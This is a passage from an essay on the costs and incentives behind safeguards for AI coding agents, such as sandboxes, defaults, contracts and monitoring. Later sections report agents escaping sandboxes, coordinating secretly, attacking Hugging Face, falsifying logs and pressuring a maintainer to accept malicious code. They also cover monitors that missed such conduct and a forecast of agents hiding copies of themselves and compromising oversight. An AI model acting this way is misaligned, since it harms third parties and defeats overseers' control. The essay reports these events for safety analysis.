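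| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | c | p | L | e | p × L × e | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Agent deletes live data | $800 | 10% | $20,000 | 60% | $1,200 | Yes |
| Line-by-line review | Serious bug reaches customers | $11,000 | 50% | $8,000 | 70% | $2,800 | No |
| Review of sensitive code only | Serious bug reaches customers | $1,100 | 50% | $8,000 | 35% | $1,400 | Yes |

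Line-by-line review fails here even though it prevents a larger loss than the sandbox does, because most of the work on a sandbox comes at the start, while review takes time with every change. In the last row, reviewing only the code that handles payments, logins and customer data passes, assuming that this code is a tenth of the total and accounts for half of the preventable loss.

Full review would be worth its cost at a company where a serious bug costs $100,000, since it would save $35,000 a year. It might also be worth it for the small business if reading the code had other benefits, such as making later changes easier, worth more than $8,200 a year. A skeptic who runs a sandbox and skims most of the agent's code may therefore be acting sensibly.

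One safeguard can also reduce the value of another. Suppose the same developer first pays $200 a year for tested backups that prevent 90% of the loss from a deletion. The expected loss drops from $2,000 to $200, so a sandbox that prevents 60% of the remainder saves only $120 and no longer pays for itself as protection against deletion alone. But backups don't protect against a leaked key. If a leak has a 5% chance and would cost $30,000, a sandbox that prevents 60% of that loss saves another $900, which makes it worth its cost again. So for developers with good backups, the main reason to use a sandbox is to protect against prompt injection and leaks.

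The weakest part of this argument is the estimate of p, the chance of an accident. It can't be estimated from the incident catalogues, because they don't record how many times agents ran without causing trouble. In the table, the sandbox is worthwhile only if the chance of a deletion is above about 6.7% a year, so a developer who puts it at 3% has no reason to use one. Vivid stories can change that developer's mind by making accidents seem more likely, but they could as easily push the estimate too high as correct it.

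The value of e is also uncertain, because even hard limits sometimes fail. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, includes a case in which a schedule capped at 17 runs started 116, according to the user's logs.

A believer in transformative AI can add another p × L × e to the right-hand side for the harm that future agents might do. A skeptic puts this extra p close to zero, so the term adds little unless L is enormous. The formula leaves out other people's losses, such as those of the rental firms' customers, unless the developer chooses to count them.

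### Whether talk of catastrophe backfires

Some people go further and argue that talk of catastrophe does harm, because it might draw attention away from present problems or make the speaker less credible. The editors of *Nature* made roughly the first argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes their view that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

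When California considered an AI safety bill, some scholars joined the opposition. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of them did so because they didn't share the premises behind the bill's justifications. This is an informal impression from two people who sympathise with the opponents, but a weak justification could plausibly turn people against a rule they might otherwise have tolerated.

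There is better evidence that warning of catastrophe is merely a weak way to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children did best. However, the study aimed to find messages that would mobilise the public behind regulation, which is very different from persuading a programmer to change a setting. The poor result for existential risk also doesn't show that mentioning it does any damage.

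Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested crowding out directly. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey site Prolific. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

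The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the third study's increase could easily be chance after correcting for the large number of tests. If concern about one risk crowds out concern about another, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

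The second study did suggest some crowding out. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third study repeated the question and found a rise of 0.11, well within the range of chance. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study looks unlikely. People in all four groups of the third study also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

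This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about developers who doubt transformative AI, because a public sample contains few of them and an average could hide a group that dismisses the warnings and stops listening. The immediate harms in the study were things like bias, misinformation and job losses, which are very different from an agent deleting a database. Participants also only gave ratings, whereas developers have to spend time setting up a safeguard.

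The experiments also don't test whether an unconvincing argument damages the credibility of the person making it, because they used headlines from a stranger. If a colleague recommends a sandbox and cites both the PocketOS deletion and the risk of an AI takeover, a developer can ignore the takeover risk and still accept the point about the database. Mentioning a takeover weakens the case for the sandbox only if it makes the developer doubt the colleague's judgement about the database.

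## The view that people can share a practice without sharing the reasons

Suppose a software team agrees that no agent may hold a key that can delete the live database. One member wants the rule because agents make mistakes. Another expects agents to pursue aims of their own within five years, and a third wants it only because the company's biggest customer asked for it. They can all follow the rule without agreeing about the future of AI. If this is typical, people who want safeguards should put less effort into changing skeptics' minds and more into rules and defaults that work whatever skeptics think.

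### Agreeing on a rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Drivers can accept a 60 mph speed limit without a theory of criminal punishment.

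Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that best deterred crime, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in a sentence would affect crime. The commission gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences.

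When a team agrees only on the practice, a skeptic can follow its rule about keys without conceding anything about AGI, but a policy that opens with a warning about superintelligence requires a concession that some developers will refuse to make. Agreeing only on the practice also saves time, which matters to developers with software to ship.

But as Sunstein points out, people can agree on a bad rule. If past criminal sentences reflected prejudice, sentencing guidelines based on them would too. Similarly, a team could unanimously require a person to approve every command an agent runs, and that person could approve them all without reading them.

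*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers focus on present harms and others on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. The paper recommends agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Both conditions seem to hold for coding agents, because the question of when transformative AI will arrive is unlikely to be settled soon and agents already have people's passwords.

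The paper's four sample areas are military AI, the integrity of public debate, protecting citizens from covert manipulation, and the publication of AI research that people could misuse. On publication, one camp worries about criminals and disinformation and the other about advanced AI becoming available to everyone, but both could support more caution.

Stix and Maas also cite historical cases. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stuck to concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost influence. These cases make the suggestion plausible, but a few chosen examples can't show that unity caused the success.

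Stix and Maas warn that a careless agreement may rest on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", when it needs something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests. Every developer on a team would agree to "use agents responsibly" without having to change anything. The rule about database keys is much better because anyone can check whether an agent has a key.

### What two opposed camps endorsed

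In 2025, two groups with very different forecasts tried to write down what they agreed on. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. In their joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups mostly don't look for one. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

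They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if it is. A sandbox is one such control. They also agreed that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want companies that build the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and they want governments to develop the expertise to track the industry. They agreed, too, that it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret.

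They still disagreed about strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two groups also disagreed about how much people can infer about real work from high scores on AI tests.

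The disagreement that matters most for safeguards is whether controls can make up for a failure of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help to manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also rejects the thesis that control without alignment is enough. Both groups would therefore put today's agents in a sandbox, but only Narayanan and Kapoor would be content to rely on sandboxes for later agents.

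The essay's shared forecasts have held up poorly. All its authors expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. Because Alpöge helped, the forecast about independent discovery hasn't strictly failed, but it looks much too cautious. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* authors, now puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

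The practical recommendations have lasted better than those forecasts because they never depended on them. Treating every AI system as possibly misaligned makes sense whether strong AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080. This is some evidence that agreement on practices can outlast agreement on predictions.

It is weaker evidence about ordinary developers. Its authors chose to work together, and most of their recommendations are for governments and AI companies. Some recommendations are also vague enough to hide disagreements, such as about how much an auditor should be able to see. None of the authors thinks transformative AI will never come.

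### Why defaults hold

Agreements still require people to discuss a rule and accept it. A default can work on people who have never thought about it.

Researchers usually measure a default's effect by comparing how many people end up with an option when they have to opt out of it with how many do when they have to opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 such comparisons, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive, and in two the default clearly reduced uptake.

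There are three common explanations for why people stick with defaults:

- **Effort:** keeping the default takes no work, while changing it might mean finding a setting and understanding it.
- **Implied advice:** people assume that whoever chose the default thinks it is a good choice.
- **Inertia:** people treat the default as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study involved each explanation. Defaults had larger effects where implied advice or inertia was stronger, but effort made no detectable difference. That may be because few of the studies made opting out hard. Real institutions sometimes do, as when Chile, which had let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, began to require a notarised statement.

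The average effect may be too high if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this, though their tests are unreliable when results vary so much. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data behind *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), which covers a broader category of small changes to how people encounter a choice. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, correcting for missing studies cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43.

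That correction may go too far. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the method assumes the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the method implies that researchers got many negative results and never published them. The same data could also appear if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones.

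The difference between an effect of 0.68 and one of 0.12 matters a lot in practice. If 40% of an agent's users would turn on a sandbox themselves, making it the default would raise use to about 73% with the larger effect, but only to 46% with the smaller one.

Neither average comes from coding tools, and there are reasons to expect defaults to have less effect there. A sandbox that blocks a download gives the developer a reason to switch it off, whereas an organ donor never notices the default again. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had little or no effect when people took longer to decide, and a developer who meets the same obstacle every day has plenty of time to decide. Jachimowicz and colleagues also describe research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Some skeptics distrust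 AI companies, so they may not take a company's default as good advice.

A default that rarely interrupts people should therefore last much longer than one that often does. For example, a sandbox that allows ordinary work should outlast frequent permission prompts.

### When the user doesn't bear the loss

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley argues that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational, because following it takes everyone's time while an attack harms only a few people. Herley estimated that phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords, caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, phishing would take an average of about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it would save even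 if it stopped every attack.

Herley also argued that users who ignore the advice often don't bear the losses. At the time, American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised bank transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days, even if they had been careless. Several large banks promised full refunds.

These arguments lead to different conclusions. Nobody should take a precaution whose burden outweighs all the harm it prevents. But if the burden outweighs only the user's share of that harm, the precaution may still be worthwhile, even though the user has no selfish reason to take it.

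If L counts everyone's losses, the earlier cost test, c < p × L × e, shows whether a safeguard is worth having for everyone combined. Let s be the share of the loss that falls on the user. A self-interested user who pays for the safeguard will adopt it only if

c < s × p × L × e

For a developer who owns the database, like Grigorev, s is close to 1 and the two tests give nearly the same result. The value of s can be much smaller for a contractor or an employee.

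In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a freelance developer uses a coding agent to maintain a hotel's booking system. She values her time at $100 an hour, and a sandbox would take her eight hours a year, so its cost, c, is $800 a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that the agent wipes the bookings, which would cost $60,000 in total, and the sandbox would prevent 60% of that loss. The sandbox is therefore worth 5% × $60,000 × 60% = $1,800 a year, more than twice its cost. But the freelancer would bear only 20% of the loss, through unpaid repairs and perhaps a lost client, while the hotel and its guests would bear the rest. The sandbox is therefore worth only $360 a year to her.

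Stories about present failures won't change her decision if she already knows that the chance is 5%, because she would have to believe it was above 11%, and an accurate account of the risk wouldn't convince her of that. Forecasts won't change her decision either. Suppose she comes to believe there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost her the equivalent of $10 million, and that her sandbox would reduce that chance by one part in a billion. That adds a tenth of a cent to the $360.

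Institutions can succeed where both arguments fail, because they can change the costs she faces.

| Change | Her cost | Her share of the benefit | Does she adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $360 | No |
| Her contract makes her bear half of any loss | $800 | $900 | Yes |
| Her insurer charges $500 less if she uses a sandbox | $300 | $360 | Yes |
| The tool comes with a sandbox that needs two hours of upkeep | $200 | $360 | Yes |

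The hotel could also refuse to hire anyone who doesn't use a sandbox. None of these changes requires her to have an opinion about AGI.

Few people are this selfish. A freelancer who cares about the hotel's losses as much as her own would behave as if s were 1 and set up the sandbox. Stories about present failures can still work on people like her, especially those about what happened to the customers.

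Contracts and insurance both have weaknesses. Even with a contract, the freelancer can't pay $30,000 that she doesn't have. Insurance can cover the hotel's loss, but if the policy pays out however careless she is, she bears less of the loss and has less reason to be careful. The insurer therefore has to require the sandbox or charge less to customers who use one. To set a sensible price, it needs to know how often agents cause accidents, and that rate can't be worked out from the existing catalogues of incidents.

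Employers are in a better position, because they pay for their staff's time and bear much of the loss. But a written rule may not be enough. Herley cites research showing that staff routinely ignored instructions to encrypt sensitive data on laptops, and that people have a limited "compliance budget", or willingness to put up with such demands. An employer can avoid relying on staff to follow a rule by never giving agents the keys to the live system.

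The law can shift a loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The $50 limit on cardholders' liability for fraud gave banks a reason to detect it, which they could do far better than their customers. A law could similarly make hosting companies bear part of the loss when an agent's command instantly destroys a database and its backups. The companies would then have a strong reason to delay deletions, though their customers might take less care and would probably pay higher prices.

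### When the reasons come apart

An agreement between parties who want different things from it can break when conditions change, which is why Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle. Suppose the team's agents improve until they almost never make mistakes. The skeptic, who wanted the rule about keys only because of mistakes, may want to drop it. The colleague who fears agents with their own aims will want to tighten it, since a more capable agent could do more with the key.

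Inertia helps protect the rule, because the team would have to decide to change it and people tend to leave existing arrangements alone. Sunstein counts flexibility as an advantage of these agreements, because people who haven't committed to a theory can respond to new facts. Here, though, the new fact would be a long run without accidents, and the team might respond by dropping the rule just as agents became more capable. The team could also agree in advance on what would justify a change, for example that an agent gets a key only after an outside test of how it behaves with one. But choosing the test would bring back some of the argument they had avoided.

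People who follow a practice without knowing the reason may also apply it badly. A developer who has a sandbox only because the tool came with one may put the live database's password inside it. A one-line explanation next to the setting would help, and it needn't mention transformative AI. Stix and Maas raise the related worry that a quick agreement can cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. A team that settles on permission prompts because nobody objects may never restrict credentials, which would protect it more.

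### Persuading whoever sets the default

Someone still has to be persuaded to choose the default, the contract or the law. But a few product managers, employers and insurers can decide for thousands of developers, and reaching them is far easier than convincing every user.

They also face different costs. A deletion that is rare for any one user happens regularly at a company with a million users, so the company can measure it and may get bad press for it. The PocketOS deletion was enough to make Railway change its service. But a company loses customers if its safeguards are annoying, and it may not bear much of its users' losses. A self-interested company applies the same cost test as the freelancer, with its own value of s, and can reach the same answer.

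Even a willing company can get the design wrong. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people who set defaults often misjudge their effects, so the company would need to test whether users keep the safeguard after a month of real work.

Different arguments may persuade developers and the people who set the defaults in their tools. A developer who thinks AGI is hype won't turn on a sandbox because of a forecast about AI, but a manager at an AI company who expects transformative AI might make it the default for that reason. Such developers could then end up using safeguards because of arguments they reject, unless the safeguards are so irritating that developers turn them off.

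## The view that present failures justify too little

A developer who worries only about deleted databases and leaked keys has good reason to keep backups, but hardly any reason to pay for a system that checks whether an agent is lying. Turning such a system on by default doesn't solve this, because a company first needs a reason to build it. Some AI safety researchers therefore think the case for strong safeguards has to include what future agents might do, even if many developers don't want to hear it.

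### Safeguards that accidents don't justify

Accidents justify only the safeguards that would have prevented them. They give developers little reason to adopt independent monitoring for deliberate deception, in which a system outside the agent's control compares what the agent reports with what it did. An ordinary log will usually show an agent's honest mistakes, so the independent system is worth adding mainly if the agent might falsify the log.

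Protecting model weights is even further from a user's concerns. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. An AI company has a commercial reason to keep its weights from rivals, but keeping them from a large state's intelligence service takes much more money and hinders the company's own researchers. Someone who uses Claude Code to maintain a shop's website loses nothing directly if a foreign government copies Claude's weights.

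This coverage argument shows only that any reason for either safeguard must be something other than users' accidents, not that either safeguard is worth having. The reason needn't involve transformative AI. For example, a government could want to protect weights because it fears what an enemy's hackers would do with today's models.

### Dropping safeguards as agents improve

If agents become ten times as reliable, p falls by 90%, and under the basic cost test, c < p × L × e, users should drop many of their safeguards. But agents that make fewer mistakes will probably also be more capable in other ways, so they could do more harm if they ever acted against their users.

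A careful user would notice that L rises too, because people give a reliable agent more access. If the loss from a typical accident grows tenfold while its chance falls tenfold, p × L stays the same. But users see every day how often an agent fails, and may not learn how much damage a failure can do until one happens. They could easily lower their estimate of p and forget to raise their estimate of L.

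A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After n independent tasks without a disaster, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per task. For 3,000 tasks, that is one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million tasks, and the agent's maker would probably have replaced the agent by then.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that future agents could cover their tracks better, so people may not get another clear warning before it is too late. In that case, a developer who counted ten incidents one year and two the next could not tell whether agents were behaving better or hiding more incidents.

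### Agents that work around a check

The value of e that a developer learns from accidents can be much too high, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get around the safeguards. An agent intent on finishing its task, or on some other aim, may treat a blocked command as an obstacle and try another route. For example, backups that prevent 90% of the loss from mistaken deletions are useless if the agent destroys them first.

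The PocketOS agent did a mild version of this when it looked for another key. A more capable agent might find ways around its controls that nobody had thought to block. If *AI 2027* is right that controls will eventually fail, testing models for dangerous aims will become more important than any sandbox.

### The contested band

To include a rare disaster in the cost test, let q be the chance that one happens in a given year and M the loss it would cause. The safeguard is worth its cost if

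c < (p × L × e) + (q × M × e)

where e can differ between the two terms. Suppose a skeptic and a believer agree about everything except q. The skeptic's q gives a low total and the believer's a higher one. Both will buy a safeguard that costs less than the low total, and neither will buy one that costs more than the high total. They disagree only if the cost falls between the two, in a band whose width is

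(believer's q − skeptic's q) × M × e

A hypothetical software firm has 50 developers, and its AI agents can access its customers' systems. Each year, the firm has a 20% chance of an ordinary accident that costs $200,000. An agent could also evade its limits and break into those systems, which would cost the firm $50 million. The skeptic puts the chance of this at 0.01% a year, and the believer puts it at 0.5%.

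| Safeguard | Cost per year | Share of ordinary loss prevented | Share of rare loss prevented | Skeptic's total | Believer's total | Who buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | $15,000 | 50% | 10% | $20,500 | $45,000 | Both |
| Independent monitoring | $50,000 | 10% | 30% | $5,500 | $79,000 | Only the believer |
| A person watching every session | $1,000,000 | 60% | 40% | $26,000 | $124,000 | Neither |

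The band for independent monitoring is $73,500 wide. The skeptic would want this monitoring at any q above about 0.3% a year, even without accepting the believer's forecast.

The same figures show how better agents can erode the skeptic's case for a safeguard. If they cut the chance of an ordinary accident from 20% to 2%, the sandbox is worth only $2,500 to the skeptic, who drops it, but still $27,000 to the believer. The sandbox is now in the contested band, though neither has changed their mind about the future.

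But the believer's total assumes the firm would bear the whole $50 million loss. A firm worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, so monitoring would be worth only $11,500 to it, and even a believer wouldn't pay for it if they considered only the firm's interests. Other people would bear most of the loss, as with the freelancer who maintains the hotel's booking system.

The band is wide here because the two values of q differ by a factor of fifty, and little evidence supports either. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of AI catastrophe applies to both values. Two incidents in July 2026 provided some evidence.

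### Two evaluations that reached real targets

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string from a practice target. Some tasks may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

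Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and some did so even though they had reasoned that it was outside their task.

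The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the strings, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring. They also researched ways to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, though all those it saw were small. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and discover what the agents had been doing.

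Later that month, AI agents took unsanctioned actions during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

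AISI's explanation of why it had left internet access open describes a clear case of erosion. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Tracking those capabilities is AISI's job, so an ordinary software team would probably do no better.

Researchers at AISI then tested eight models in simulated versions of such exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles and seldom said that an attack would be wrong. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs. A low rate of misconduct may therefore mean only that an agent isn't yet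 able to misbehave. The figure for Astra is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, with rates of 1% or less. But they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

There is also direct evidence that some checks fail against this kind of conduct, and that it takes testing to find out which. Separately from the AISI test, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises that a setup error had connected to the internet. It examined three in depth and tested whether its monitors would have caught them. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read a model's reasoning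 afterwards would have missed the worst one, because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

The Hugging Face attack also shows how a large number of agents can defeat a sandbox. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a hole in a given week, a single agent would take about four years on average to find one. With 1,200 agents working independently, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one finds a hole within a week, and it could then tell the rest through a message board.

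### Whether the risk is now a present one

Events in July 2026 showed that agents can work around controls, cooperate without permission and attack strangers. A skeptic can accept this without a forecast, as a fault in existing software. Part of the kind-of-failure argument can therefore rest on near-term reliability, at least for organisations that run very capable agents on hacking tasks.

It doesn't establish that agents have lasting aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task. OpenAI's agents are a harder case, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool a scoring program.

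Cotra nevertheless considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. In August 2026, she thought that within six months agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies might then compromise the company's monitoring and recruit its later models. A skeptic can accept every fact in METR's report and still reject this forecast.

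The incidents also don't give us a value of q for ordinary users. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Many of those agents may never have had internet access, so the second rate could be much too low. Still, the gap suggests the rate depends heavily on the model and the setup. Neither figure comes from agents doing everyday programming.

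### Who tightened safeguards afterwards

OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some of its work that let models run code or reach the internet, then adding stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It is also using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning and is further restricting access to model weights, one of the safeguards that users' accidents don't justify.

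AISI said it would add finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic also set new requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

These responses are weak evidence about skeptics. All three organisations already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and each had just had an incident. At OpenAI, at least, earlier signs hadn't led to enough action. A team there had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

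Firms that only use agents show little sign of a change. In *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, Townsend (2026) describes security chiefs adding guardrails in September, but their aim was to stop agents with too many permissions from causing unintended harm, which is an argument from present failures. The following month, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action.

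In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87% of 3,600 decision-makers saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control AI. More than half said their AI could act on its own. Their dissatisfaction could come from the July incidents. It could equally come from problems inside their own organisations, since a survey covered by Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, found that most firms had already seen agents exceed their limits. All these figures describe a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone tightened safeguards after July.

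### What skeptics can reply

One reply is that these failures occurred in unusual tests. The agents had hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and their usual filters were off. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them open internet access and disabled the filters.

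This is a good reason not to apply AISI's 21% figure to someone fixing a website, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI, which had tried to keep its agents off the internet. Settings can also become permissive by accident, as they did in Anthropic's exercises, and some developers choose bypass mode on a machine with full network access.

Skeptics can also say that ordinary security engineering covers all of this. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. In AISI's case, a careful reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's main advice to businesses is to get the security basics right. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*,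 found that security professionals most often protect AI with general-purpose tools they already have.

Ordinary security also covers deliberate wrongdoing. Banks have long assumed that some of their staff will steal, so they don't let one clerk both request and approve a large payment. The same rule would stop an agent from approving its own code. The kind-of-failure argument is therefore strong against a developer who relies on backups and permission prompts, but much weaker against a firm that already plans for dishonest insiders.

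But even good engineers can fall behind. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. AISI says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant, and that a more capable agent might have succeeded. Controls designed to stop malicious insiders are also expensive, and a firm that expects only honest mistakes from its agents has little reason to extend those controls to them.

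The most practical reply is that a safeguard protects people only if someone pays for it. In the invented firm, independent monitoring costs $50,000 and is worth $5,500 to the skeptic. If the skeptic controls the budget, a warning about future AI won't get the monitoring funded unless it raises their q about thirtyfold.

Lowering the cost may be easier. If an AI company could monitor the agents of 10,000 such firms for $20 million a year, each firm's share would be $2,000, and monitoring would pass the skeptic's own test. But users gain so little from protecting model weights from theft by a state that even a small fee would be hard to justify to them. The AI company or a government would have to pay, so its leaders would be the ones who need convincing.

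## How earlier security practices spread

In 2015 most web pages loaded over unencrypted connections, and today very few do. Developers have also adopted two-factor login, safer cloud storage and routine code review, but other protections annoyed people so much that they clicked past them or switched them off. These histories are good evidence on whether a practice can spread among people who don't worry about the threat it addresses, but weaker evidence about people who think the threat is imaginary. A developer who skipped two-factor login in 2021 knew that thieves steal passwords, whereas a skeptic may deny that agents will ever have aims of their own.

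### Web encryption

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, anyone along the route, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can read or alter the page. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation confirms that the site's operator controls its domain name.

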